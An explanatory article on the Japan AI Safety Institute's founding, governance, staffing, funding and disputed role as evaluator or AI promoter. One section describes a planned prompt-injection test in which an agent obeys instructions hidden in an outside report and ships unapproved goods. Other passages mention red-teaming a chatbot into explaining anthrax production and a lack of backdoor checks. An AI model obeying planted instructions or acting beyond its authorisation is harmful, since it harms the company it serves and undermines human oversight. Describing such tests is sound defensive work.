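# Disputes over the mandate and capacity of the Japan AI Safety Institute

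## What is the Japan AI Safety Institute, and who controls it?

The Japanese government set up the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024 to study how to evaluate the safety of AI systems. There are disputes over whether it has enough staff and money, whether it works as an evaluator or as part of Japan's policy of promoting AI, and whether it should have legal powers over AI developers. Its critics include the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). The party's emergency proposal of 19 December 2025, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言*, demanded that the institute be drastically strengthened.

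Since late 2023, several governments have given the name "AI safety institute" to a public body whose technical staff work out how to test advanced AI systems. Some of these bodies also test models with the companies that build them. The UK opened the first in November 2023, inside its science and technology ministry, and the United States placed another in its standards agency. The Japan AI Safety Institute was the third, according to its January slide deck, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI) 概要と2024-25成果* (2026). Both older bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. The UK one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

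Japan has kept the word "safety" and defines it broadly. The Japan AI Safety Institute's annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), includes fairness, privacy, protection against attacks and transparency in its definition, and counts psychological and economic harm as risks alongside physical harm. The definition covers both a hiring tool that discriminates and a model that helps someone break into a network.

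### Founding

The institute grew out of Japan's 2023 G7 presidency. In May 2023 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida proposed the Hiroshima AI Process, a negotiation among the G7 countries on international rules for generative AI. They agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct in October and a wider policy framework in December, according to the timeline in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2024). Kishida also joined the UK's AI Safety Summit online on 2 November, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

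The LDP asked for a Japanese institute before the government announced one. The party's digital policy headquarters made the request in *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), an emergency proposal issued on 14 December 2023. The party praised the government's speed so far but warned that other countries were already looking past rule-making to the practical work of making AI safe. It wanted a cross-ministry research institute set up "at once", with experts in national security, cybersecurity and AI. The institute was to work closely with its British and American counterparts, set standards, carry out research and train people in AI governance. The party also asked the government to secure the necessary budget and to consider legislation requiring companies to comply with the AI guidelines the government was then drafting.

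A week later, on 21 December, Kishida told the government's AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts that meets with ministers, that Japan would open an AI safety institute in about January. According to the minutes, the Cabinet Office's *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), he said that international concern about AI safety was rising, that Britain and the United States had created research bodies, and that Japan needed one that could work with them on evaluation methods and standards. His description of the institute overlapped with the party's, but he did not mention the party's proposal in those remarks. The party had also pointed to the British and American institutes, so both it and Kishida were probably reacting to those two countries.

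The launch slipped by a few weeks, to 14 February 2024. Later party papers take the institute's existence for granted, though they sometimes read like founding documents. In its April 2024 white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), the LDP asks that the institute serve as the national hub for AI safety evaluation. The paper also reprints an outline for an AI law that a group of party members drew up two days after the launch. The outline calls for strengthening the "newly created" institute.

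### Structure and control

The institute has a name, a director and a website, but its secretariat sits inside another organisation, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). The IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, a type of public corporation that carries out government tasks at some distance from the ministries. Two of them supervise it: the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency. (The English slides of the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) call the IPA the "Innovation Platform Agency". It is the same body, and its Japanese name has not changed.)

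Two committees share the job of deciding what the institute does, which is separate from supervising the IPA. The upper one is a liaison conference of senior officials from the participating ministries and the heads of the partner research bodies. Under its charter, the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート関係府省庁等連絡会議 設置要綱* (2024), it considers government policy on AI safety, and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, acts as its secretariat. At the launch, the government expected the conference to meet two or three times a year.

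The steering committee, the lower of the two, handles the institute's own projects. It meets about once a month, and the institute's director chairs it. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI セーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱* (2025), the committee's charter of March 2025, lists twenty ministry officials and five people from the partner bodies, including the institute's own secretary general, as members. A smaller group, made up of the members from the Cabinet Office, METI and the ministries for communications and for education and science, plus secretariat staff, meets about once a week. The charter contains no voting rule. If a matter needs coordination between ministries, the secretariat is to seek the Cabinet Office's support.

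Official pages give different numbers of participating ministries, partly because the number grew and partly because the method of counting changed. Ten ministries and agencies took part at the launch, counting the Cabinet Secretariat's national security and cybersecurity units separately. The attendance list in the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第３回）議事要旨* (2025) shows that the ministries of health, agriculture and land were also attending by March 2025, which would make thirteen. The institute now counts the two Cabinet Secretariat units as one and gives the total as twelve, as of April 2025.

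The number of partner bodies has stayed at five. Four do research: the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, RIKEN (a large public research institute), the National Institute of Informatics and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. The fifth is the IPA itself. Under an August 2024 partnership agreement, they carry out joint research and surveys with the institute and give it advice and information.

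Akiko Murakami has led the institute since it opened. She began as a language-processing researcher at IBM Japan and later moved to the insurer Sompo Japan. At the first liaison conference, on 29 February 2024, she told the ministries that she would hold the directorship alongside her company post, according to the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回） 議事要旨* (2024). In July 2026 she was still director while also serving as group chief data officer of Sompo Holdings. She has three deputies, one of whom, Suguru Nishimura, is also secretary general and runs the secretariat. At the first conference, Sanae Takaichi, then the minister for science and technology policy, asked the ministries to provide staff as well as advice. Many of the staff have since come on temporary secondment from ministries and companies, which still employ them.

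No single minister is responsible for the whole institute. The Cabinet Office comes closest to controlling it, since it runs the conference that considers policy and handles coordination between ministries, but it does not supervise the IPA. METI and the Digital Agency jointly supervise the IPA, yet METI holds only one of the twenty ministry seats on the steering committee, while the communications ministry holds three. The director chairs that committee and can shape projects within a policy that others set.

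### Tasks and roles

The institute's first task list appears in the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), a paper from the month of the launch, under the label "provisional". It has three headings:

- Surveys and criteria for safety evaluation. This covers research on standards, checking tools, technology against disinformation, and AI and cybersecurity; work on criteria and guidance; and study of a test environment for AI.
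- Methods for carrying out safety evaluations.
- Cooperation with counterpart bodies abroad, such as the British and American institutes.

The Japanese text repeatedly uses the verb *kentō*, to examine or consider. The institute was to examine criteria, methods and what a test environment might look like. Its listed tasks did not include testing or approving a particular company's model before release. In January 2026 the institute still presented the same tasks in almost the same words, but without the label "provisional".

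The institute describes three roles in addition to its tasks. In the January 2026 slides, the first is to support the government through surveys and work on evaluation methods and criteria. The second is to be Japan's hub for AI safety, which means gathering the latest work from industry and universities, bringing companies together and keeping in touch with institutes abroad. The third is to maintain links with research bodies, mainly the partners. The wording varies between documents. By July 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) listed the research links under the hub role and gave leadership in international coordination as the third role. The annual reports had described the third role in international terms since February 2025.

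None of these versions includes supervising developers. In July 2024, Kenji Hiramoto, then the secretary general, gave a talk on AI regulation titled *AIと規制について*. He wrote on the title slide that the institute was not a department in charge of regulation, so he was offering only general information (Hiramoto, 2024).

### The "unique situation"

In its annual reports, the institute describes what it calls its "unique situation". It says that AI products change every month or quarter, that the subject runs from system security to copyright, and that its staff are "thinking as we run". It also compares Japan's arrangement with those of other governments. In the UK, it writes, a single ministry makes both policy and technical decisions, and in the European Commission one team both administers the law and promotes the use of AI. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and the ministries issue policies and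 directives, and the institute then investigates evaluation methods and standards on that basis.

In its report, the Japan AI Safety Institute counts its position inside government as an advantage because it can promote national policy on AI safety directly. Later in the report, it describes the drawbacks of being what it calls a "virtual organization". Its member bodies have different information management policies and computer systems, and the layers of governance make it hard to respond flexibly and promptly. It adds that limits on civil servants' pay and conditions make hiring harder. The two passages are hard to reconcile unless the advantage is access to ministries and the drawback is having so many of them involved.

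Public bodies rarely complain about their own design in print, which gives the passage some weight, although any organisation that wants more staff and freedom has a reason to describe its constraints. The report gives no example of a decision that the layers delayed, but the problem did last. The Japan AI Safety Institute made the same complaint, in nearly the same words, in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025), where it also promised a new information-sharing system to deal with policy and technical matters together. A year later, the institute still listed the incompatible information policies as a problem.

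### The AI Act

Since 2025 Japan has also had a general law on AI, the AI Act, which the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed on 28 May of that year and which came fully into force on 1 September. The government argued for the law in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）* on the grounds that Japan lagged in developing and using AI and that many of its citizens worried about the risks. The purpose clause, in the bilingual text of Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), is to promote AI research, development and use in a comprehensive and planned way, for the benefit of people's lives and the economy. The Act addresses risks in its basic principles, which cite crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as reasons for the state to ensure transparency. The Act also creates an AI strategy headquarters in the cabinet, headed by the prime minister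 and including every other minister. The headquarters drafts an AI Basic Plan, the government's programme for AI policy, which the cabinet then adopts. The first plan dates from 23 December 2025, and the government revised it in July 2026.

The institute was fifteen months old when the Diet passed the Act, but Articles 1 to 25, which cover the Act's purpose, duties, policy measures, plan and headquarters, do not name it. Two of these articles are indirectly relevant to it. Article 16 directs the state to study AI trends and cases of harm and to give guidance on the results, and the institute now plans to offer technical support for this work. Article 25 allows the headquarters to ask for cooperation from the heads of incorporated administrative agencies, which include the IPA.

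The Diet's committees also left the institute out of the supplementary resolutions they attached to the bill, which tell the government what to bear in mind when it applies the law. The House of Representatives Cabinet Committee's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025) has fifteen points and the House of Councillors Cabinet Committee's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025) has twenty, and none of them mentions the institute. Some of the points would have suited it. Both committees asked for research on alignment, the problem of making AI act in line with human values and purposes, and the upper house committee wanted a system for detecting AI accidents early. Both also wanted less division between ministries, but they were referring to the new headquarters.

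The institute does appear in the AI Basic Plan, where the government promised to strengthen it fundamentally, starting by roughly doubling its staff. The cabinet can revise the plan under Article 18 by its own decision, so the government can widen or narrow the institute's role in it without a vote in the Diet.

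## Does the institute have enough staff and money?

In January 2026 METI judged that the institute did not have enough staff or money. About 30 people worked there at the time, many of them part-time or alongside another job. The government has since given the institute much more money, but has not shown that its staff has grown to match.

### Headcount

Four documents give counts from the winter of 2025–26: the LDP's emergency proposal of December 2025; the institute's recruitment guide, *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025); the Japanese edition of its annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026); and the Cabinet Office's paper on strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026).

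| Date | Staff | Who is in the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | 30 | Not specified | LDP proposal |
| 26 December 2025 | 35 | 20 full-time staff and 15 others | Recruitment guide |
| March 2026 | About 30 | Full-time and part-time staff | Annual report |
| 7 April 2026 | 31 | Includes people who also hold posts at the IPA or RIKEN | Cabinet Office |

The gap between 30 and 35 probably reflects different ways of counting people with two jobs. The Cabinet Office's April number may also be out of date, since it had also used 31 in January. The fact sheet in the recruitment guide is dated 26 December 2026, evidently a misprint, since the guide dates from a year earlier. Two of the three executives in the guide were also part-time, and only the secretary general, Suguru Nishimura, had no other post.

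These counts do not separate seconded staff from direct hires, or engineers from administrators. In mid-February 2026 the Cabinet Office began asking ministries to second more staff to the institute. Its plan, which it was still adjusting in April, was for 13 people. Five would work on guidelines for fields such as healthcare and robotics, on data quality and on certification. Three would handle AI security and national security, and three would run the organisation, including its accounts, contracts and personnel. The other two would deal with foreign institutes and survey how people use AI. None of the 13 posts was specifically for testing models, but the institute was recruiting researchers and engineers separately.

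### Criticism from inside government

In a plan for spending supplementary funds, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), METI wrote that the institute's staff and budget had been weak since 2024, leaving its safety and security functions insufficient. METI noted that the UK institute built its own evaluation tools. It also wrote that Japan lacked proper arrangements for incidents in advanced AI systems whose causes are hard to trace, and feared this would discourage companies from using or developing AI.

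The plan's remedy is fairly modest. METI's targets for March 2027 were one guide and one risk-testing tool for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), three datasets, one evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems. These would give the institute more to test with, but they do not include evaluating a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

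The Cabinet Office was harsher in *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, its January response to the party's proposal. It wrote that the institute lacked the research capacity to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself, and that it produced only guides for companies because it was short of people and money. Both offices were arguing for spending, which gave them a reason to stress the shortage, but the criticism also reflects on them because they share responsibility for the institute.

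### The party's proposal and the prime minister's target

The Liberal Democratic Party's subcommittee on AI and web3 heard from the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, on 26 November 2025, according to the meeting list in the party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026). The subcommittee's emergency proposal followed on 19 December and set two goals that the party wanted the government to reach quickly.

One goal was for AI developers around the world to commission the institute to evaluate frontier models before announcing or releasing them. The institute would at first rely on other public agencies and private bodies, and later build the skills and research base to do the work itself. It would also seek cooperation agreements with the main developers. The other goal was to strengthen its evaluation of cybersecurity, including attacks and defences that use AI, by hiring specialists and working with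 institutes abroad.

The subcommittee then made five requests:

1. Use the UK institute as the benchmark for both the quality and the number of staff, and begin by expanding from 30 people to 60 with the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025.
2. Have every ministry send staff on secondment, with more than one from each ministry involved in digital policy.
3. Let the institute hire Japanese and foreign experts on its own authority, with flexible salaries above civil service levels.
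4. Make the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor of the institute's work, and have it and METI provide stable operating grants.
5. Consider hosting an AI summit in Japan soon.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi set a much higher target the same day: 200 staff, on a par with the UK. Citing growing anxiety about AI safety, she told the ministers responsible for AI strategy and for METI to bring in people from industry, universities and every ministry. The excerpts from her instruction in the Cabinet Office's papers contain no deadline.

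The government's plan to double the staff predates the party's proposal. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported on 12 December that the draft AI Basic Plan called for doubling the staff "immediately". The cabinet adopted that target on 23 December, with the UK institute's size as the benchmark, according to the passage reprinted in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026).

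The target of 60 staff was therefore shared, while the figure of 200 came from Prime Minister Takaichi. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office drew up a roadmap with staffing targets of 60 and then 100 people. It runs to the end of fiscal 2028, in March 2029. Even if the institute meets both targets, it will have only half the staff Takaichi asked for.

### Money by fiscal year

The known sums come from supplementary budgets, which the Diet passes partway through a fiscal year. The institute's share was ¥380 million in fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2025, the government set aside ¥8.8 billion to strengthen it, about 23 times as much. The Cabinet Office planned to transfer that money to METI on 30 January 2026, two months before the fiscal year ended, and METI would then pass it to the IPA.

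The Cabinet Office's papers do not give a recurring budget for the institute in either year. They also do not show what the IPA and the partner institutes contribute from their own budgets, although some of the institute's staff hold posts at those bodies. Under METI's plan, the IPA receives the money from a supplementary budget, so further payments are not guaranteed, even though the plan calls it an "operating grant", a term that normally refers to regular funding. In January the Cabinet Office was still looking for a stable source of funding.

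The ¥8.8 billion also has to pay for work outside the institute. The Cabinet Office's list of uses includes methods for checking AI output in Japanese, safety guidelines and checking tools for AI agents, and a study of how to evaluate frontier models before release. It also includes research on robots that work alongside people, which the institute is to contract out to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. The Cabinet Office does not break down the total. Under METI's plan, the IPA also passes work to private companies.

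Esa Koskinen, the volunteer director of the group AI Safety Tokyo, wrote in a forum post that the institute had a "massive $56M budget". Koskinen ties this figure to the fiscal 2025 supplement of ¥8.8 billion, which comes to $56 million at about 157 yen to the dollar. But the supplement is a one-off sum, not an annual budget, and some of it is for other organisations. At the same exchange rate, the fiscal 2024 supplement was worth about $2.4 million.

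Koskinen, who declared that he was seeking money for Japanese safety groups, including his own, calls the institute's funding "overabundant". That description and METI's complaint about a weak budget could both be fair, because METI was describing the years before the large supplement arrived. ¥8.8 billion is about ¥280 million for each of the institute's 31 people. An organisation that small would struggle to spend so much well without contracting out a large part of it.

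### Comparison with the UK

The Japanese institute has far fewer staff than its UK counterpart. In September 2025, the Cabinet Office put the UK institute's staff at more than 200, including 90 specialists, with a target of 300. Three months later, the Japanese institute had at most 35.

Spending is harder to compare because the Cabinet Office's table mixes years. It compares Japan's fiscal 2024 supplement with the UK institute's initial budget of £100 million, or about ¥20 billion. The British figure is more than 50 times the Japanese one. Japan's fiscal 2025 supplement is a little under half of the initial British budget, but that comparison also mixes years.

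How understaffed the institute looks also depends on which counterpart it is compared with. In its annual report, the institute put its American counterpart and the European Commission's AI Office at about 60 people each. By those figures, doubling its staff would bring it level with both. The UK is the most demanding comparison, but it is the relevant one if the institute is to test frontier models before release, as the LDP wants.

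### Pay, turnover and equipment

To do that work, the institute would need people with scarce skills, not just more staff, and technology companies want the same people. In January 2026 METI and the IPA were adjusting the IPA's pay rules to allow higher and more flexible salaries. When a company seconds someone to the institute, the IPA pays the company at the IPA's own rates, according to the recruitment guide. A company that pays its engineers more presumably has to cover the difference, which favours large firms with a business reason to send someone.

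Koskinen argues that many of the institute's staff come through ordinary government channels and know or care little about AI safety. He bases his account on conversations with staff and people close to the institute, and gives no figures. In its recruitment guide, the institute does ask for basic knowledge of AI and safety in every post, and for development experience in the technical team, but the guide does not show who was hired.

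Some turnover is built into the institute's staffing. The 13 ministry secondees would stay for one or two years, so some would leave soon after learning the work. The LDP still wants them because it sees secondment as a way to train AI safety specialists for every ministry. That may be good for the government as a whole, but it does less to build a lasting team at the institute. The institute also advertises itself to company staff and researchers as a step towards their next job. It offers highly specialised people part-time secondments of two or three days a week, which may bring in experts who wouldn't move full-time.

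Evaluators also need computing power and access to the models, and that access depends on the developers, whatever the institute's budget. The Cabinet Office noted that institutes abroad had dedicated test facilities, and that the UK institute had priority access to computing and privileged access to leading models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the UK institute's experts using a custom algorithm to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. Such red teaming, or testing a system by attacking it, takes specialist staff and tools that generalists on short postings could not easily replace. Japan's fiscal 2025 supplement is meant to help with facilities, but for frontier models the Cabinet Office's list includes only a study and steps towards a dedicated test facility.

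### In-house skill or a small hub?

There is a reasonable case for keeping the institute small. Japan's national laboratories already have expertise in AI safety, and hiring their researchers would weaken the institute's own partners. The National Institute of Informatics, for example, built datasets for making Japanese-language models safer, which the AI Safety Institute then shared with other countries. In the consultations on strengthening the institute, one participant wanted to preserve the variety of research at the partner bodies. Another, quoted in the Cabinet Office's April paper, called for strengthening the institute with some, but not all, of the people and money now spread across several bodies.

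The Cabinet Office objects that the institute has not worked well as a hub either, because it merely used the laboratories' results and did not direct their work. The institute had also begun outsourcing to companies such as NEC, which helped build a tool for detecting harmful output that the institute published under its own name. Outsourcing can be sensible, but even a hub needs some in-house staff, though not necessarily 200, who can specify the work and judge the results.

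How large the institute should be depends on the task. Laboratories and contractors can build datasets or study robots over months or years. Pre-deployment evaluation, in which an outside body tests a model before release, is harder to divide among organizations because the developer has to trust everyone who handles the unreleased model and the testers may have little time. The same applies to sensitive cybersecurity work, so the case for a permanent in-house team is stronger for both.

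The institute's task list is also growing. The April plans cover industry guidelines, certification, AI incidents and training for emerging countries. Members of the government's working group asked how much of this the institute could do with its resources, and suggested that the Cabinet Office's AI office might have to take on public outreach. Without firm priorities, a staff of 60 could have no more people for each task than a staff of 30.

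### Promises and results by late 2026

The government delivered most clearly on money, with the ¥8.8 billion supplement. The staffing promise is harder to check. The cabinet promised to double the institute's staff "immediately", but this had not happened three months later, in March 2026, when the institute had about 30 people. The ministries were supposed to send their secondees by about July. The institute's July 2026 overview gives no headcount, and it is unclear whether the staff had reached 60 by late in the year.

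The institute's July overview shows that it had replaced the six teams in its March report with three groups, for strategy and planning, evaluation research, and safety verification. The new structure gives testing more prominence, but does not show how many people work on it.

Progress on the party's other requests was slower. In April the Cabinet Office still had to work out how to provide stable funding and become a joint supervisor, which would require a change in the law. The July overview did not yet list the Cabinet Office as a joint supervisor. In its May white paper the LDP again asked for more staff and secondees, higher pay and a secure financial base, which suggests that it did not consider the matter settled. It also wanted the Cabinet Office's AI office to at least double its staff, so that office and the institute may compete for the same officials. The government was aiming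 to host the summit in 2028 or later, since Switzerland had already announced that it would host the 2027 one.

The draft of the revised AI Basic Plan, which went to the AI strategy headquarters in July, again promised to strengthen the institute by hiring technical experts and building up its evaluation facilities. But the passage on staffing no longer included the promise to double the staff or the comparison with the UK.

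## Is it an evaluator or part of Japan's effort to promote AI?

Up to mid-2026, the institute both evaluated AI and supported Japan's effort to promote it, but most of its published work was guidance and tools for companies to test their own AI. It took part in joint tests with foreign institutes, but its lists of work included no frontier model that it had evaluated alone.

### Two official descriptions

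Japan's Cabinet Office describes the institute both ways in its April 2026 paper on how to strengthen it. The Cabinet Office first calls the institute a "public third-party body" that checks the safety and reliability of AI from an expert and neutral position. Ten slides later, it says the institute's purpose is to have the information and technology needed for trustworthy AI and to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Akiko Murakami, the institute's director, opened her 21 May slides with the second description and left out the first.

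The second description is older than the paper. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba used almost the same words about Japan in December 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). At the same meeting, the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, credited an LDP team with the vision of the world's most "AI-friendly" country. The cabinet later put the phrase into the AI Basic Plan.

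The Cabinet Office gave the Japan AI Safety Institute three missions. Two are to spread good AI products and to make Japanese industry more competitive through international standards. Only the third, preventing AI from harming people, property or national security, is mainly about safety.

### What the guides ask of developers

The Cabinet Office's list of the institute's achievements begins with two guides, one on what to evaluate and one on red teaming. The institute published both in September 2024 and revised them in March 2025. The guides are voluntary and written for managers at companies that build large language models or put them into products.

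The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIの戦略を支えるAIセーフティ* (2024), a summary of both guides, lists the evaluation guide's ten headings: harmful output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. Under each heading, the guide describes the state a developer should aim for and gives examples of risks and things to check. The company's own managers do most of the testing and repeat it at suitable points while they develop, supply and run the system. The institute adds that involving people outside the project, or another organisation, can make the evaluation more objective.

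The red-teaming guide is closer to a manual, with 15 steps in three stages. The company first forms a red team, settles the budget, plan and test environment, and agrees on whom to alert if something breaks. The team then works out what could go wrong, designs attacks, carries them out and keeps a record. Afterwards it analyses the results, reports them and follows up on the repairs. Under the guide, the first round should normally come before release, with more later as needed, and a company that lacks the staff should hire outside testers.

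*AIセーフティ・インスティテュート2026年度以降の活動の方向性について* (Murakami, March 2026) describes a risk from AI agents and a way to test for it. In the example, a company's agent reads outside reports, plans production and sends out shipping orders. It follows instructions hidden in a report and ships goods that nobody has approved. This risk falls under the guide's security heading, under which outsiders should not be able to change what a system does by tampering with it. To test for it, an evaluator plants instructions in a document and tries to make the agent use a tool it was not meant to use. The evaluator checks whether the agent did anything dangerous along the way, even if it finished its task, and how the company would respond. This was planned work, since the existing guides centre on language models and the institute still had to extend them to agents.

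Some items involve no attack. Under data quality, the developer should keep its training data in good order and know where the data came from. The institute turned this into a question for assessors about whether the company properly manages the origin of its data. A company may find gaps by asking itself that question, but outsiders would have to trust its answer.

### Tools and benchmarks

In September 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute released an open-source tool that puts the guides into practice. It reuses the automatic testing functions of existing software, such as the UK institute's Inspect, and adds test data and questions based on the guides. The Japanese institute said in its annual report that companies needed specialist knowledge and a lot of trial and error to turn the guides into tests. About ten companies joined a task force that October to suggest improvements.

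The institute also launched a project that month to build a shared benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing AI systems. Murakami presented the project in May 2026 as JAI-Trust and called the benchmark the foundation for the institute's future evaluations. The project's groups had spent the year to March on design and sample data, so the benchmark was not yet ready to run on a model.

The Cabinet Office presents this approach as a way to take the best from other countries. It says the UK and the US build evaluation skills inside government, the EU relies on law, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea draw on open-source tools and researchers. In Japan, companies and the government would write the benchmarks together, and the government would use them to evaluate AI. Companies would help write tests that their own products might have to pass. This is common in technical standard-setting,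 and such tests can still have value, but someone other than the companies should set the pass mark and decide whether to publish a failure. The Cabinet Office's April paper does not assign either decision.

### The industry working group

The institute set up a working group with industry in March 2025, explicitly to promote the use of AI as well as to spread safety evaluation, according to its *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*. More than 30 organisations take part, in four subgroups on healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard).

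Experts, mostly from companies, choose uses of AI that have business value, try out evaluations, and write guides and reports. The ministries attend as observers, and the Mitsubishi Research Institute, a private think tank, runs the secretariat. In a briefing on the group, the Japan AI Safety Institute wrote that guides and results from such experts would help society accept AI. It also wrote that it had so far mainly been "making the yardstick" and now had to use it on actual AI.

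The group's safety work has substance even though its purpose is promotional. One planned robotics test would use simulated buildings to check whether a care robot pushing a wheelchair avoids an escalator. The same robot should also lead a child by the hand to the escalator, so it can't pass by avoiding escalators altogether. A robot maker and a wheelchair user would both want that test. Their interests would conflict if the robot failed and the maker still wanted to sell it, and the working group is not designed to settle that kind of dispute.

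The institute's guide for chief AI officers, published in March 2026, has less to do with evaluation. It advises companies on appointing an executive to run their AI work, and its aims include maximizing return on investment as well as reducing risk. This is useful management advice, but a neutral evaluator would have little reason to write it.

### Joint tests with foreign institutes

The institute looks more like an evaluator in its work abroad. It belongs to a network of government AI institutes and similar bodies from ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. The Cabinet Office credits Japan with leading the network's work on joint testing. By July 2025 the network had published reports on its second and third joint exercises, the second of which aimed to improve how institutes evaluate models in different languages. Such exercises improve the testers' methods and give a small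 institute practice, but they fall short of deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

The institute also takes part in smaller exchanges. In January 2026 it joined a red-teaming challenge in Singapore and brought Japanese security companies. In October it announced that it had held its first joint technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart. Thirty people attended over two days, and the Korean side presented its red teaming of multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

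### Frontier models and access to developers

The Cabinet Office complained that the institute could not evaluate AI by itself and did not check models for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's opinions. The Cabinet Office listed tests of how people could misuse frontier models only as future work. Under its roadmap, the institute would first build a test environment and then, by March 2029, evaluate risks such as help with chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement. In May, Murakami still described the ability to evaluate AI as something the institute was working towards.

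The only agreement with a developer in the institute's latest annual report is a memorandum with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. They signed it on 29 October 2025. The Cabinet Office lists three main areas of cooperation:

- sharing information and good practice on model evaluation
- developing tools and benchmarks to assess what models can do and what risks they carry
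- exchanging views on trends in AI and its future development.

None of these memoranda guarantees the institute access to a model before release. The Cabinet Office plans for the institute to test new products from companies that have signed such memoranda, once the test environment exists. In the paper that sets out this plan, the Cabinet Office says the American centre has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for tests before release.

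On the day of the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Prime Minister Takaichi, and Murakami joined them. Takaichi thanked the company for working with the institute on safety, helping with government use of AI, and supporting start-ups. She also said she hoped for further investment, such as a development base in Japan. If the institute later found a serious fault in a Claude model, it would have to report on a company that the government was trying to attract.

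### Mythos and the July 2026 plan

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its skill at hacking. Murakami discussed the case in her May slides. She wrote that the most advanced AI was beginning to find software flaws and support attacks faster and on a larger scale than people could. She concluded that models' cyber abilities needed practical testing, and noted that the UK institute was already testing various models.

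Two months later, in the draft of the revised AI Basic Plan, the government gave the Japanese institute the more specific work of this kind of gathering information on the cybersecurity abilities of AI models and evaluating them. The task is part of a wider security package, Project YATA-Shield, under which the government also plans to warn infrastructure operators and use advanced AI to look for flaws in its own systems. The draft's cybersecurity passages did not name Mythos, but they warned that AI was already finding previously unknown flaws.

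Another item in the draft puts the institute at the centre of a national capacity to evaluate models, assess technical safeguards and share information in a crisis. The government also wants a way to use the institute's results in rules, guidelines and the work of ministries. This could change the institute's role more than the cyber tests would, because a bad result might then lead to a new rule. The draft also keeps the government's aim of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

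Even the UK institute may not always get access to new models. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. If the report is right, Japan could build an institute as large as the British one and still be unable to test an important model before its release.

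### The argument over independence

One argument that the institute serves to promote AI is that it depends for money and staff on officials who want rapid adoption. METI, which helps supervise the institute's host agency, is responsible for industry, and the Cabinet Office runs the government's drive to get more people using AI. These officials may not welcome a finding that a popular product is unsafe.

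Murakami also works for the insurance group Sompo, which raises a separate question about conflicts of interest. The Cabinet Office wants the institute to develop benchmarks for particular industries, including finance, so her employer could have an interest in the result. This potential conflict is less direct than if she worked for a frontier developer and tested its models. She told the ministries about the arrangement at the start, and there is no evidence that she has favoured Sompo. A rule that she stand aside from work on finance would deal with much of the problem.

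The institute's director was also deputy chair of the study group whose interim report led to the AI Act. The chair, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, told ministers in December 2024 that the group wanted to avoid excessive regulation that would hold back innovation, while taking essential measures. He named the institute's work on safety methods as an important response to risk, so the director had helped design a policy that gave her own institute a role.

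Murakami's seat on the panel is weaker evidence of a conflict than it may look, because governments usually consult the head of a technical body when they prepare a law in its field. The panel included people from Fujitsu, NEC and NTT, but also academics, lawyers and a consumer adviser, Yuka Kakinuma. At the December meeting, one member called for strict laws against fraud that uses AI, and another wanted ministries to check whether employers were already breaking the law with AI hiring tools. The minutes do not name the speakers. Murakami's role does show that she is close to the people who make AI policy, which matters if the institute ever has to criticise that policy.

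### Does promotion need a trusted evaluator?

Officials reply that safety and promotion support each other because people avoid technology they don't trust. Daichi Saito of Japan's Cabinet Office made a version of this argument to the industry working group in March 2026. He cited a survey in which 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI in 2024, compared with 70% in the US and 81% in China. He also said that Japanese companies worried more about the risks and saw less benefit than American and German companies did.

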